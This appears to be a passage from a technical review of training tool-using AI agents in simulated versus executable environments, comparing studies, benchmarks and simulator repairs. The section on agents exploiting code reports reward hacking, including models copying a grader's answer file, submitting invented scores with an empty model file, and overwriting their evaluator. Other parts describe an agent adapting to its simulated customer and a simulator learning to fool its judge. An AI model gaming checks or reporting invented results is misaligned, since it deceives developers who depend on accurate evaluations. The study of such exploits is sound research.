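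All these studies had an independent way to check whether the agent had succeeded. In a fully simulated environment, the judge also relies on tool responses that may be false, so its false positive rate could well be higher.

### An agent that adapted to its simulated customer

An agent can also become too dependent on its simulator when the reward comes from a state check. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of LOGIGEN's tasks, without the usual fine-tuning beforehand. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one, which makes its replies very predictable, and 1.0 in the other.

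The agent with the predictable customer earned a higher reward during training, and its reward also rose faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench at different stages of training, with either the familiar model or GPT-4.1 as the customer:

| Customer in the test | Agent trained at temperature 0.1 | Agent trained at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | high scores, no decline | no decline |
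| GPT-4.1 | rises, then falls; in retail, it peaks around steps 600 to 700 and then drops sharply | stable or improving, and eventually ahead |

Zeng and colleagues show the test scores only as curves, so the size of the decline is unclear. They call the result "user-simulator hacking" and think the agent learned to phrase its messages in ways that drew extra hints or favourable replies from this particular customer.

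The results show that the agent came to depend on its training customer. It can't simply have become worse at using the tools, because it still did well with DeepSeek-V3.2. But this doesn't prove that it exploited the customer, because ordinary overfitting would produce the same curves. After thousands of conversations with one predictable partner, an agent might just become worse at understanding anyone who writes differently.

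The higher training reward doesn't show whether the agent exploited the simulated customer either. A customer run at low temperature may make fewer odd mistakes, and its consistency makes GRPO's comparison between attempts depend less on luck. Either effect could speed up learning without any exploitation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the customer broke its instructions more often as training went on, for instance by disclosing information too early. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often this happened or include an example conversation.

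The agent probably didn't exploit the state check. To earn the reward, it had to leave the database in the right state, with or without undue help from the customer. The false positive rate a could therefore have been close to zero throughout, even though the agent became worse with an unfamiliar customer.

It is also unclear how general the effect is, because the agents trained by Bao and colleagues later lost their advantage with their training customer. But whether the cause is exploitation or overfitting, a developer testing with the training customer would have missed the decline.

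There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of an agent learning to exploit a simulated tool, but the opportunity exists. Simia-RL's simulator reads the whole conversation, so if the agent writes that a manager has already approved a refund to the gift card, the simulator may produce a response that agrees. The judge is the same model, so it may well accept the simulator's mistakes. The survey by Li and colleagues describes how simulated responses become less realistic when an agent explores situations that are new to the simulator. Reinforcement learning would then favour any unrealistic responses that help the agent earn a reward.

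### Agents also exploit code

Executable environments have loopholes too, and agents use them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, in a sandbox where they could read files and run commands. The tasks could be solved honestly, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts like those in public benchmarks.

In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, noticed that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

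Thaman counted how often each model used such an exploit, both on the standard tasks and on harder versions that required more honest work but had the same loopholes:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. Comparing them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although their training also differed in other ways.

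An attempt counts as an exploit in these percentages even if its answer is correct, as o3's copied identifiers were, so they are not false positive rates. They also can't be applied directly to customer service, where the agent usually has only a fixed set of tools and can't open the grader's files. In τ-bench, the agent would have to find a flaw it can reach through those tools, such as a check that overlooks a duplicate refund.

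Thaman tested finished models, but training can make the problem much worse. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. In a different experiment, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with better tests. Wrong rewards seem to do the most damage when the agent can learn to produce them, whether they come from code or a model judge.

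Loopholes in code are often easy to close once someone has found them. Thaman restricted file access, protected the checking programs and made their requirements stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

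## Agents trained in simulated and in executable environments

Errors in simulated tools matter for training only if they make the agents worse. To check this, developers can train one agent with simulated tools and another with executable ones, then give both the same test. Several teams have done roughly this, with conflicting results about which agent is better.

### What a fair comparison needs

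Both agents should start from the same model, practise the same tasks and learn with the same algorithm. They should also have the same training budget, which can be measured in attempts, time or money. Giving both agents the same number of attempts favours the simulator if each simulated attempt costs more, as is usually the case.

The reward should be the same too. This is hard to arrange, because code can check the final data only in an environment that stores data. If one environment has real tools and a state check while the other has neither, a difference between the agents could come from the tools or from the reward.

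Agents trained in simulated and in executable environments should be compared in an environment that neither was trained in, since an agent can do well in a simulator that lets its mistaken actions succeed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes a stricter test, which repeats the agent's simulated actions in the real environment. More of the actions remained valid when the simulator had access to past recordings and a record of the state than when it had only a prompt.

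The results of reinforcement learning also depend partly on chance, so researchers should repeat each training run several times. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Real and simulated office programs

Li and colleagues, who built Simia, ran the most direct comparison. They used OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated conversations. They then gave it 64 steps of GRPO on tasks with a single program, either with the real programs or with o4-mini simulating them. The test had harder tasks that needed two or three programs:

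| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the real programs | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent trained with the simulator did better, even though the test ran on the real programs, which should have favoured the other agent. But the test was small: most of the published percentages fit 51 tasks with two programs and 55 with three. If so, the agent trained with the simulator solved about five more tasks out of 106, and two equally good agents could easily differ by that much.

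Li and colleagues attribute the result to the simulator's more informative error messages, such as the one about a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break. If they are right, better messages in the real programs should close the gap. A calendar program already has the data it needs to name the conflicting appointment, so a developer could rewrite its messages by hand, or o4-mini could write them while code continued to handle the data. Training a third agent on real programs with these improved messages would show whether simulating the tools adds anything beyond the messages. The change would probably close at least part of the gap.

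Only one example supports this explanation, and there are other possibilities. o4-mini solves 86.3% of the two-program tasks and 70.9% of the three-program tasks itself, so its messages may have given away parts of the solution. The reward may also have differed. o4-mini judged the attempts in the simulated environment, but it is unclear whether o4-mini or OfficeBench's own checking code provided the reward with the real programs.

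There is no sign that the agent came to depend on the helpful messages, since it did well with the real programs' short ones.

In customer service, reinforcement learning with the simulator added less. On τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, it raised the average score of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1% to 42.8% and that of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from 49.3% to 51.0%. Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent with τ²-bench's real tools because that would require a simulated user. This is a weak reason, since their own environment also simulates the user, and other teams have combined simulated users with executable tools.

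### The same tasks with GPT-5 in place of the code

Wang and colleagues compared the executable environments of Agent World Model with a version in which GPT-5 simulated the tools, using the same tasks and toolsets. They based the simulated version on Simia and DreamGym, which the survey by Li and colleagues classifies as simulators that describe the state in ordinary language.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,315 tasks, then tested them on benchmarks that had no part in training. BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) mainly tests whether a model writes the right tool calls, and MCP-Universe uses real services for things like maps and financial data. In a separate experiment, they kept the executable tools and varied the reward. These are all the scores together, in percent:

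| Test and model size | Before training | GPT-5 as the tools | Code tools, judge alone | Code tools, check code alone | Code tools, judge with check code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCL, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCL, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
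| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Average | 30.0 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 36.2 |

With the full reward, the agents trained on code beat those trained with GPT-5 in all nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that consistent data give a more stable learning signal than a language model's responses.

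The column for the judge alone suggests instead that the advantage of executable tools depended on the judge also seeing what had changed in the database. When the judge saw only the trajectory, the agents with executable tools averaged 30.4%, about the same as the 30.6% of the agents with simulated tools, so accurate tool responses made no visible difference on their own. The agents with simulated tools presumably also got their reward from a judge that saw only the trajectory, because an environment simulated by GPT-5 has no database for check code to read.

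This still favors executable tools, because the better reward requires a real database. But it suggests that developers who use simulated tools may lose more from the weaker reward than from the invented responses.

The gains also depended on how much of the history the agent could read, a setting unrelated to the tools. Wang and colleagues let the agent read only its most recent turns, both in training and in the tests. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter agent on the full history instead, it scored 55.4% on BFCL and 15.9% on τ²-bench, about the same as before training. If the runs with GPT-5 used a different setting, that difference alone could explain the gap at that size.

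Some individual comparisons are also very close. The published MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest agent led its counterpart trained in simulation by one task. The 14-billion-parameter agent trained for only 32 steps.

### Larger agents and better-informed simulators

The agents trained with reinforcement learning in the two studies above had at most 14 billion parameters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports experiments with a 35-billion-parameter agent and a 397-billion-parameter model that the Qwen team had trained specifically to simulate environments. The tests used real tools.

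One experiment trained agents in simulated versions of OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle tasks like email and scheduling. Training with a specialised simulator raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8. The quality of the simulator therefore seems to matter, but the experiment had no agent trained in an executable environment for comparison.

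Even the specialised simulator was of little use when it knew too little about the state. In a second experiment, the agent learned to work with tools such as file systems and databases. These are its results on two benchmarks whose checks are code:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without extra instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
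| Simulator with a summary of the hidden state and instructions for each turn | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The extra instructions told the simulator, for example, to return an error or withhold part of a result. They also contained the final state that a correct solution would reach. The Qwen team prepared these instructions from successful attempts by strong agents in real tool environments, so the best results with simulated tools still depended on real ones. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the agent may have improved because the simulator had better information or because the tasks contained useful difficulties, which developers could equally program into real tools.

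The Qwen team trained one web search agent with a simulated search engine and another, for comparison, with a live one. The agent trained with the simulated engine scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, and the agent trained with the live engine scored 45.6%. The simulated engine returned results from 1,000 invented worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows that fixed the facts and the correct answers. Its search results never gave the full answer, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

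This is good evidence that practice in an invented world can carry over to the real web. But the two agents must have trained on different questions, because a live search engine can't answer questions about invented worlds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Each world also had a database, so the simulator had to make up much less than Simia's does.

### When one small model plays every role

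TRUSTEE should be a hard case for simulation because a single 8-billion-parameter model invents the tasks, plays the user and the tools, and judges the result. Tang and colleagues still report that it improved Qwen3-8B on every test they used. The score rose from 39.9% to 46.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. On τ²-bench, it rose from 24.0% to 26.0% in airline, from 43.0% to 45.6% in retail and from 15.8% to 17.5% in telecom.

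Given the sizes of the three task sets, the τ²-bench gains amount to only one, three and two additional successes, a total of six across 278 tasks.

Tang and colleagues also compared TRUSTEE with agents trained in the executable environments of EnvScaler and Agent World Model. With Qwen3-8B, TRUSTEE scored higher in nearly every comparison, but with Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The systems differ in their tasks, rewards and methods as well as in their tools. TRUSTEE's adjustable difficulty seems especially important. When Tang and colleagues fixed it at the highest level, the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell to 41.5%, erasing three quarters of the gain. Developers could adjust the difficulty of executable tasks similarly.

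Most of the tools TRUSTEE simulated were also services that keep no state between calls, and Tang and colleagues write that they don't know how well the method would work for tasks like booking flights. Agents trained with TRUSTEE improved a little on τ²-bench, where the tools change data, but this doesn't show that a small model can simulate such tools.

EnvACE, in which the agent writes the responses to its own tool calls, was tested in a more controlled comparison. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 30.0% on τ²-bench before training, 31.2% after ordinary GRPO and 36.7% with EnvACE. When separate models played the agent and the tools, the score was 35.5%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on using the same model for both. The gains were uneven. The score rose from 28.0% to 44.0% in the airline domain, which has only 50 tasks, but fell from 20.8% to 17.3% in telecom. At 4 billion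 parameters, the average rose by only 0.6 points.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the invented responses became more useful. In a single test run, an agent that could rehearse each task twice with EnvACE before acting scored 38.0% on τ²-bench, compared with 32.2% when it rehearsed with the untrained model and 31.4% without rehearsal. This test measured whether the rehearsals helped, not whether the tool responses were correct.

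### The results side by side

This table collects the main results for reinforcement learning. The gains are in percentage points over the same model before reinforcement learning. For τ²-bench, they are averages in which each type of task counts equally, so they differ slightly from some of the overall scores above:

| System and agent | Tools in training | Source of reward | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
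| Simia, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | o4-mini | o4-mini as judge | OfficeBench, two and three programs | +6.9 and +7.2 |
| The same agent | real programs | unclear | OfficeBench, two and three programs | +3.0 and +1.3 |
| The same agent | o4-mini | o4-mini as judge | τ²-bench, airline and retail | +2.7 |
| Agent World Model, Qwen3-8B | code | judge with check code | τ²-bench | +8.0 |
| The same agent | GPT-5 | probably a judge alone | τ²-bench | +5.4 |
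| TRUSTEE, Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B as judge | τ²-bench | +2.1 |
| EnvACE, Qwen3-8B | the agent itself | Qwen3-30B as judge | τ²-bench | +6.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B agent | specialised simulator | list of conditions for the result | QwenClawBench | +7.1 |
| The same agent | Qwen3.6-Plus | list of conditions for the result | QwenClawBench | −0.1 |

Only the two pairs from Simia and Agent World Model compare simulated with executable tools for the same agent and test, and their results conflict. In each pair, the researchers' own approach did better. This need not reflect bias, since people naturally spend more effort tuning the system they are developing.

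Comparing rows from different studies is even riskier. Three teams measured how much training in the same executable environments improved Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, each relative to its own score for the untrained model:

| Training environment | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | +11.5 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| Agent World Model | +8.0 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

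Tang and colleagues appear to have trained at least some of these agents themselves, and the teams probably set up the benchmark differently. Even so, the measured benefit of one environment varies by up to 14 points between teams, far more than the difference between simulated and executable tools in either direct comparison.

The number of environments can also matter more than their kind. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest agent in only 10 of their executable environments, it performed much worse than before training. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

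### Fine-tuning on simulated conversations

The evidence for simulated tools is stronger in supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B either on conversations recorded with executable tools or on the same number of conversations written entirely by a language model. On τ²-bench, with 5,000 conversations of each kind, training on the simulated conversations gave better results. On OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection of tasks such as web shopping, the two kinds gave about equally good results.

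The agent may have done better on τ²-bench because it had better examples to copy, rather than because the tools were simulated. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's side of the simulated conversations as well as the tool responses. On OfficeBench, where o4-mini had also produced the recorded examples, the simulated conversations had no advantage, but that comparison used only 76 examples of each kind.

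Simulation helped mainly because it could produce more data. Qwen3-8B scored 49.3% on τ²-bench after fine-tuning on all 90,000 simulated conversations, compared with 35.7% after fine-tuning on the 5,000 recorded ones. The simulated conversations were variations on the recorded ones, so even this result depended on an executable environment.

SimSAT, the system by Lee and colleagues that invents its applications from scratch, doesn't have that limitation. They tested it on OfficeBench and on AppWorld, which has executable versions of nine everyday applications, none of which appeared in the training data. They averaged each score over eight test runs:

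| Fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenging | OfficeBench, two programs | OfficeBench, three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| Stateless simulator | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| SimSAT | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| Teacher (GLM-5.1, no extra training) | 86.5% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 74.3% |

The large gains on AppWorld show that fine-tuning on simulated data can prepare an agent for unfamiliar executable tools. But the table includes no agent trained on the same teacher's work in executable environments, so it can't show whether training with executable tools would have been better.

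Much of the AppWorld gain seems to come from copying the teacher. Even with the stateless simulator, which keeps no record of earlier calls, the agent achieved more than half of the full improvement. It could still learn from the teacher how to look up a tool's description or loop over a list of items, even when the list contradicted an earlier one.

Fine-tuning can also tolerate some errors because developers can discard bad conversations before training. A model judge removed failed conversations from SimSAT's data, and people disagreed with 8 of 100 conversations it had accepted. Some wrong tool responses remained. The successful conversations included 469 lookups that depended on an earlier change, and another judge found 88.7% of the responses to these lookups valid and consistent. In reinforcement learning, such errors can also distort the reward.

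### When the training data resemble the test

Simia's fine-tuning data for customer service came from airline and retail conversations much like those in τ²-bench. Xu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with Simia's method on other tasks as well:

| Test | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Agent trained with Simia's method |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 41.2% | 49.3% |
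| τ²-bench, telecom | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| BFCL, fourth version | 44.0% | 19.8% |
| VitaBench (food delivery, shops and travel) | 11.4% | 1.8% |

The agent improved on the two kinds of task in its training data and got worse on everything else. Format may explain part of the decline. Tang and colleagues found that some trained agents scored almost zero on BFCL until the team changed the required tool-call format. But the lower telecom score fits the simpler explanation that the agent had learned airline and retail tasks rather than a general skill.

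The decline was probably caused more by narrow data than by simulated tools. SimSAT's data were also simulated, but they covered 65 applications, and agents trained on them did well with unfamiliar tools. An agent trained on a few thousand recorded airline and retail conversations might have declined similarly.

Gains over an untrained model can also be misleading. In Li and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 3.9% of OfficeBench's two-program tasks because it kept producing long, repetitive reasoning. Fine-tuning on Simia's data raised this to 58.8%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the untrained model scored 63.2%, and fine-tuning on Simia's data lowered it slightly, to 61.3%. The two teams also selected different tasks, but most of the gain in Li and colleagues' tests must have come from fixing the repetition, because the model could evidently already do office work.

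### Testing with simulated customers

Most of these agents never trained with τ²-bench's tools, so the benchmark is a reasonably neutral test of tool use. It is a less neutral test of conversation because its customers are simulated. For Simia, o4-mini played the customer in training and GPT-4.1 played the customer in the test, and both may be more polite and forthcoming than people.

An agent could therefore learn to rely on complete and orderly answers without losing points on the test. Changing the model that plays the customer can expose some of this reliance, as it did when Zeng and colleagues' agent scored lower with GPT-4.1, but it can't reveal reliance on habits that all simulated customers share. Agents trained with executable tools and a simulated customer have the same problem, so even a fair comparison on τ²-bench wouldn't show how either kind of agent would do with real customers.

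Comparing agents in conversations with people would require a large study. If two agents succeed about 60% of the time and differ by 5 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 1,500 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The larger of the two studies that used people in τ-bench had 495 conversations in total.

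## Repairing simulators and testing whether they are good enough

Existing comparisons don't settle whether agents learn better from simulated or executable tools, so a developer who wants to use a simulator has to test that specific simulator. Repairing its known faults first often makes sense.

### Supplying the data and the code

Simulators drift partly because they have to work out the current state from the conversation. A developer can avoid this by storing the state separately and putting it in every prompt, together with the tool's code. Liu and colleagues tested general models under these conditions, and the models still got most state changes wrong. The team then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, for this task, using 6,230 recorded tool calls from environments outside the test.

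More than half of the states that the fine-tuned model got right, 45.3% in all, were in calls that should have left the data alone:

| Changes due | Calls | Fine-tuned 4B model | Best general model in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 58% | 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| All calls that should change something | 300 | about 27% | 23% |

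The small model is cheap and slightly more accurate, but it still gets the state wrong in nearly three quarters of the calls that matter most. It succeeds on 2% of calls that should make exactly five changes.

The mix of training examples also mattered. A version trained only on state-changing calls got more states right, 47.5% overall, but it never wrote the correct response to a call that should fail or change nothing, and tended to report success instead. An agent practising with it could try a forbidden refund and read that the refund had gone through, even though the simulator had correctly left the data unchanged.

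Liu and colleagues also replaced the large models in EnvScaler, the system that generates executable environments, with the small fine-tuned model. After the change, 204 environments passed EnvScaler's quality threshold instead of 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the quality filter covers data similar to the model's training data. A more lenient checker would also pass more environments, so the increase is weak evidence of better quality.

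A more basic limit of this repair is that a developer who has both the state and the code can usually just run the code. Giving them to a language model makes sense mainly when the code can't run outside the company's own systems.

### Using rules where rules are enough

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulator's work between code and language models. Code first checks that the tool exists, that the call includes every required argument, and that each argument has the right type. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as a call that gives "Apple Inc." to a tool that expects the stock symbol AAPL. If the call passes, a model writes the tool's response and updates a short record of the state. At the end, a model judge compares this record with a checklist for the task.

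In a test, the checks accepted every correct call and caught every formatting error, but they caught only 63 to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the model. This repair stops a simulator from accepting malformed calls, but the simulator could still accept about a third of well-formed but wrong calls.

Zhang and colleagues built Gecko for planning rather than training. An agent tries out a plan in the simulator, revises it if the judge finds something missing, and then uses the successful plan as a guide when it works with the real tools. On a set of multi-turn tasks from BFCL, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.0% to 72.0%. They then removed one part at a time:

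| Version of Gecko | Success rate with real tools |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.0% |
| Without argument checks | 70.5% |
| Without the record of the state | 68.0% |
| Without the judge's feedback | 61.5% |
| All parts combined in one prompt | 58.0% |
| No simulator | 61.0% |

The record of the state helped more than the argument checks, which fits the earlier evidence that a simulator's memory matters. The single-prompt version gave worse results than using no simulator. This is a reason to be wary of relying on one prompt for the whole simulation, although the figures measure how well a simulator helps an agent plan, so they may not carry over to training.

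### Writing the tool once

A language model can write a tool once as code instead of answering every call itself. LOGIGEN and EnvScaler do this, as does *VULCAN*, which builds 14 executable environments with 232 tools from the tools' specifications. This removes the drift that occurs when a simulator loses earlier information.

A mistake in the code, however, recurs until someone fixes it. If the model writes a product-return tool that requires a receipt number, the tool will reject every valid return that lacks one. A language model answering calls directly might make this mistake only occasionally. But a consistent mistake is easier to notice, and the developer only has to fix it once. *ToolVerse* (2026), which also has a model write the tools in Python, discards toolsets that repeatedly fail to work reliably.

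Models fine-tuned on 78,000 training examples from *VULCAN*'s environments improved by 12.2%, 10.5% and 15.8% in three sets of evaluations. These gains are relative to the same models before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the executable tools contributed.

Documentation may not be enough to reproduce a particular service. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), tools written from documentation alone returned generic error messages, while tools written with the help of recorded behaviour reproduced the service's specific error codes and response structure. An agent that has to recover from errors needs to practise with the ones the service returns.

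### Mixing real and simulated tools

Developers can combine real and simulated tools. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, runs programs with real programming tools and uses mock versions of other services. Some of the mock tools follow fixed rules and others rely on a language model. The reward for a complete episode can come from a database comparison or from software tests. When the correct sequence of calls is known in advance, the system can also reward each call that matches it exactly, so a false tool response doesn't affect that reward. The paper doesn't report how much the mix of tools contributed to the system's results.

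Zhang and colleagues tried a different mix on τ²-bench, running read-only tools on the benchmark's real database and simulating the tools that change data. The agent could then plan with real order details without risking a wrong refund. GPT-5-mini's success rate on airline tasks rose from 57.0% to 65.0%.

This mix can give the agent contradictory results. Suppose the agent returns the lamp in simulation and then looks up the order. The real database still lists the lamp as "delivered" because the simulated return didn't change it. The simulator has to correct the lookup from its own record, or the agent will see a result that implies its return failed.

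For training, it is usually better to use code for the tools that change data, because the reward depends on those changes and language models are especially bad at predicting them. The simulator can handle tools that don't use the database, such as a search for advice on lamp bulbs.

### Asking a simulated user to behave like a person

The cheapest way to repair a simulated user is to change its prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. These are the results on 50 airline and retail tasks:

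| Measurement | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that propose a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
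| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated user less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also made the user twice as uncertain as real people, and the user showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration.

More than half of the drop in the index comes from one of its six parts, the reaction to errors, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1. That part counts rare words, so small changes can move it a lot. The higher calibration error is more worrying, because the agent's success rates with the simulated user moved further from its success rates with people. Fifty tasks with one model can't show that prompting never works, but a developer can't assume that a more human-sounding prompt makes a better simulated user.

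### Training the user on human behaviour

Training a simulator on human conversations is meant to remove the assistant-like habits that remain after prompting. When Naous and colleagues used their trained simulator, UserLM-8B, in conversations about programming and mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the simulator is realistic. But UserLM-8B also leaves out much of a complicated request, and an agent will do worse if the user never tells it what it needs to know. The lower score alone therefore doesn't show whether the conversations were realistically difficult or the simulator was poor.

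*MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta and two universities, trains user simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The models first learn to predict people's messages to chatbots, then learn from conversations in which people also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the models for simulating people well, including 13 kinds of behaviour found in those reports, such as changing requirements partway through or answering a clarifying question incompletely.

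The researchers then trained agents with either this simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents trained with the new simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 in tests with all nine other simulated users. This is stronger evidence than a realism score because it measures what the agents learned, but the tests did not include human users.

The evidence on realism in *MIMESIS* is harder to interpret. The paper reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeds in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4% when leading general models play the user. Its trained simulators come within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people when the agent was GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the gap reflects a stronger agent, and a simulator that matched 63.6% would be making the tasks too hard.

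Another approach rewards a simulator directly for passing as human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a model judge a person's earlier messages and two replies, one by that person and one by the simulator. The judge gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems clearly human, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is:

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

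A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the simulator's replies from real ones. Scores above 5 earn nothing extra because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

The researchers also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. Before reinforcement learning, people picked the simulator's reply 49% of the time in chatbot conversations and 41% in Reddit discussions. Afterwards, they picked it 57% and 50% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the 57% may mean that the simulator's replies still exaggerate the features people look for in a human reply. The test also used single replies without a private brief, so it doesn't show whether such a simulator could keep to its goal throughout a refund conversation.

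### Varied and difficult users

An agent that practises with several kinds of user should depend less on the habits of any one of them, but the evidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues' agent generalised better after training with a less predictable user. Bao and colleagues trained agents with a mixture of users, some of whose sentences were inaudible. On booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 77.8%, compared with 74.6% after training with a clear user. Three runs of the same training setup differed by up to 6.1 points, so the 3.2-point improvement could easily be chance.

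Difficult simulated users can expose an agent's weaknesses, provided they still want what their brief describes, because a user who changes the request can make any agent fail. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, a simulator that tracks which parts of the goal are still open, plans the user's next move and then writes the message. For each task, a search over 20 conversations revises the planning instructions to make the agent fail more often. The search penalises conversations in which the user never reveals necessary information, contradicts itself or stops pursuing its goal.

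They measured how often an agent would succeed four times in a row on the same task:

| Tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary user | Gemini 3.8 Flash, StressSim | Kimi K2.6, ordinary user | Kimi K2.6, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (bookings) | 91.6% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 38.4% |
| τ-bench, retail | 32.0% | 10.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| τ-bench, airline | 24.4% | 7.6% | 20.0% | 7.2% |

Model judges rated 92% to 100% of StressSim's first conversations with these two agents as valid. This compares well with simulated users that follow hand-written difficult habits. For one that kept going off topic, only 66% of retail conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash were valid.

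The search may also find conversations that are invalid in ways the judges miss, much as an agent can learn to exploit a lenient judge. A person should read some of the failures before a developer blames the agent. The success rates are close to a worst case for each task, so they don't show how an agent would do with ordinary customers. Sharma and colleagues didn't train agents with these users, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that harder practice doesn't necessarily help.

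### Testing the tools

The test that takes the least work compares single calls in the simulator and in real code. Both must start from the same data, or the simulator may fail only because its data doesn't include the customer. *MCP-Persona* reconstructs the state that existed before each recorded call and loads it into the simulated tool.

The test should include many calls that change data and should score the response and the resulting state separately, as Liu and colleagues' benchmark does. An average over all tools can still be misleading. For example, a simulator could handle 95% of calls correctly but get every customer return wrong because it always omits the refund.

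A simulator that passes this test may still drift, so the next step is to replay whole sequences of calls in both environments. In *Schema* (2026), an agent writes a program that predicts how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The agent is given a similar replay tool, which runs recorded interactions through the program and compares the predictions with the actual results.

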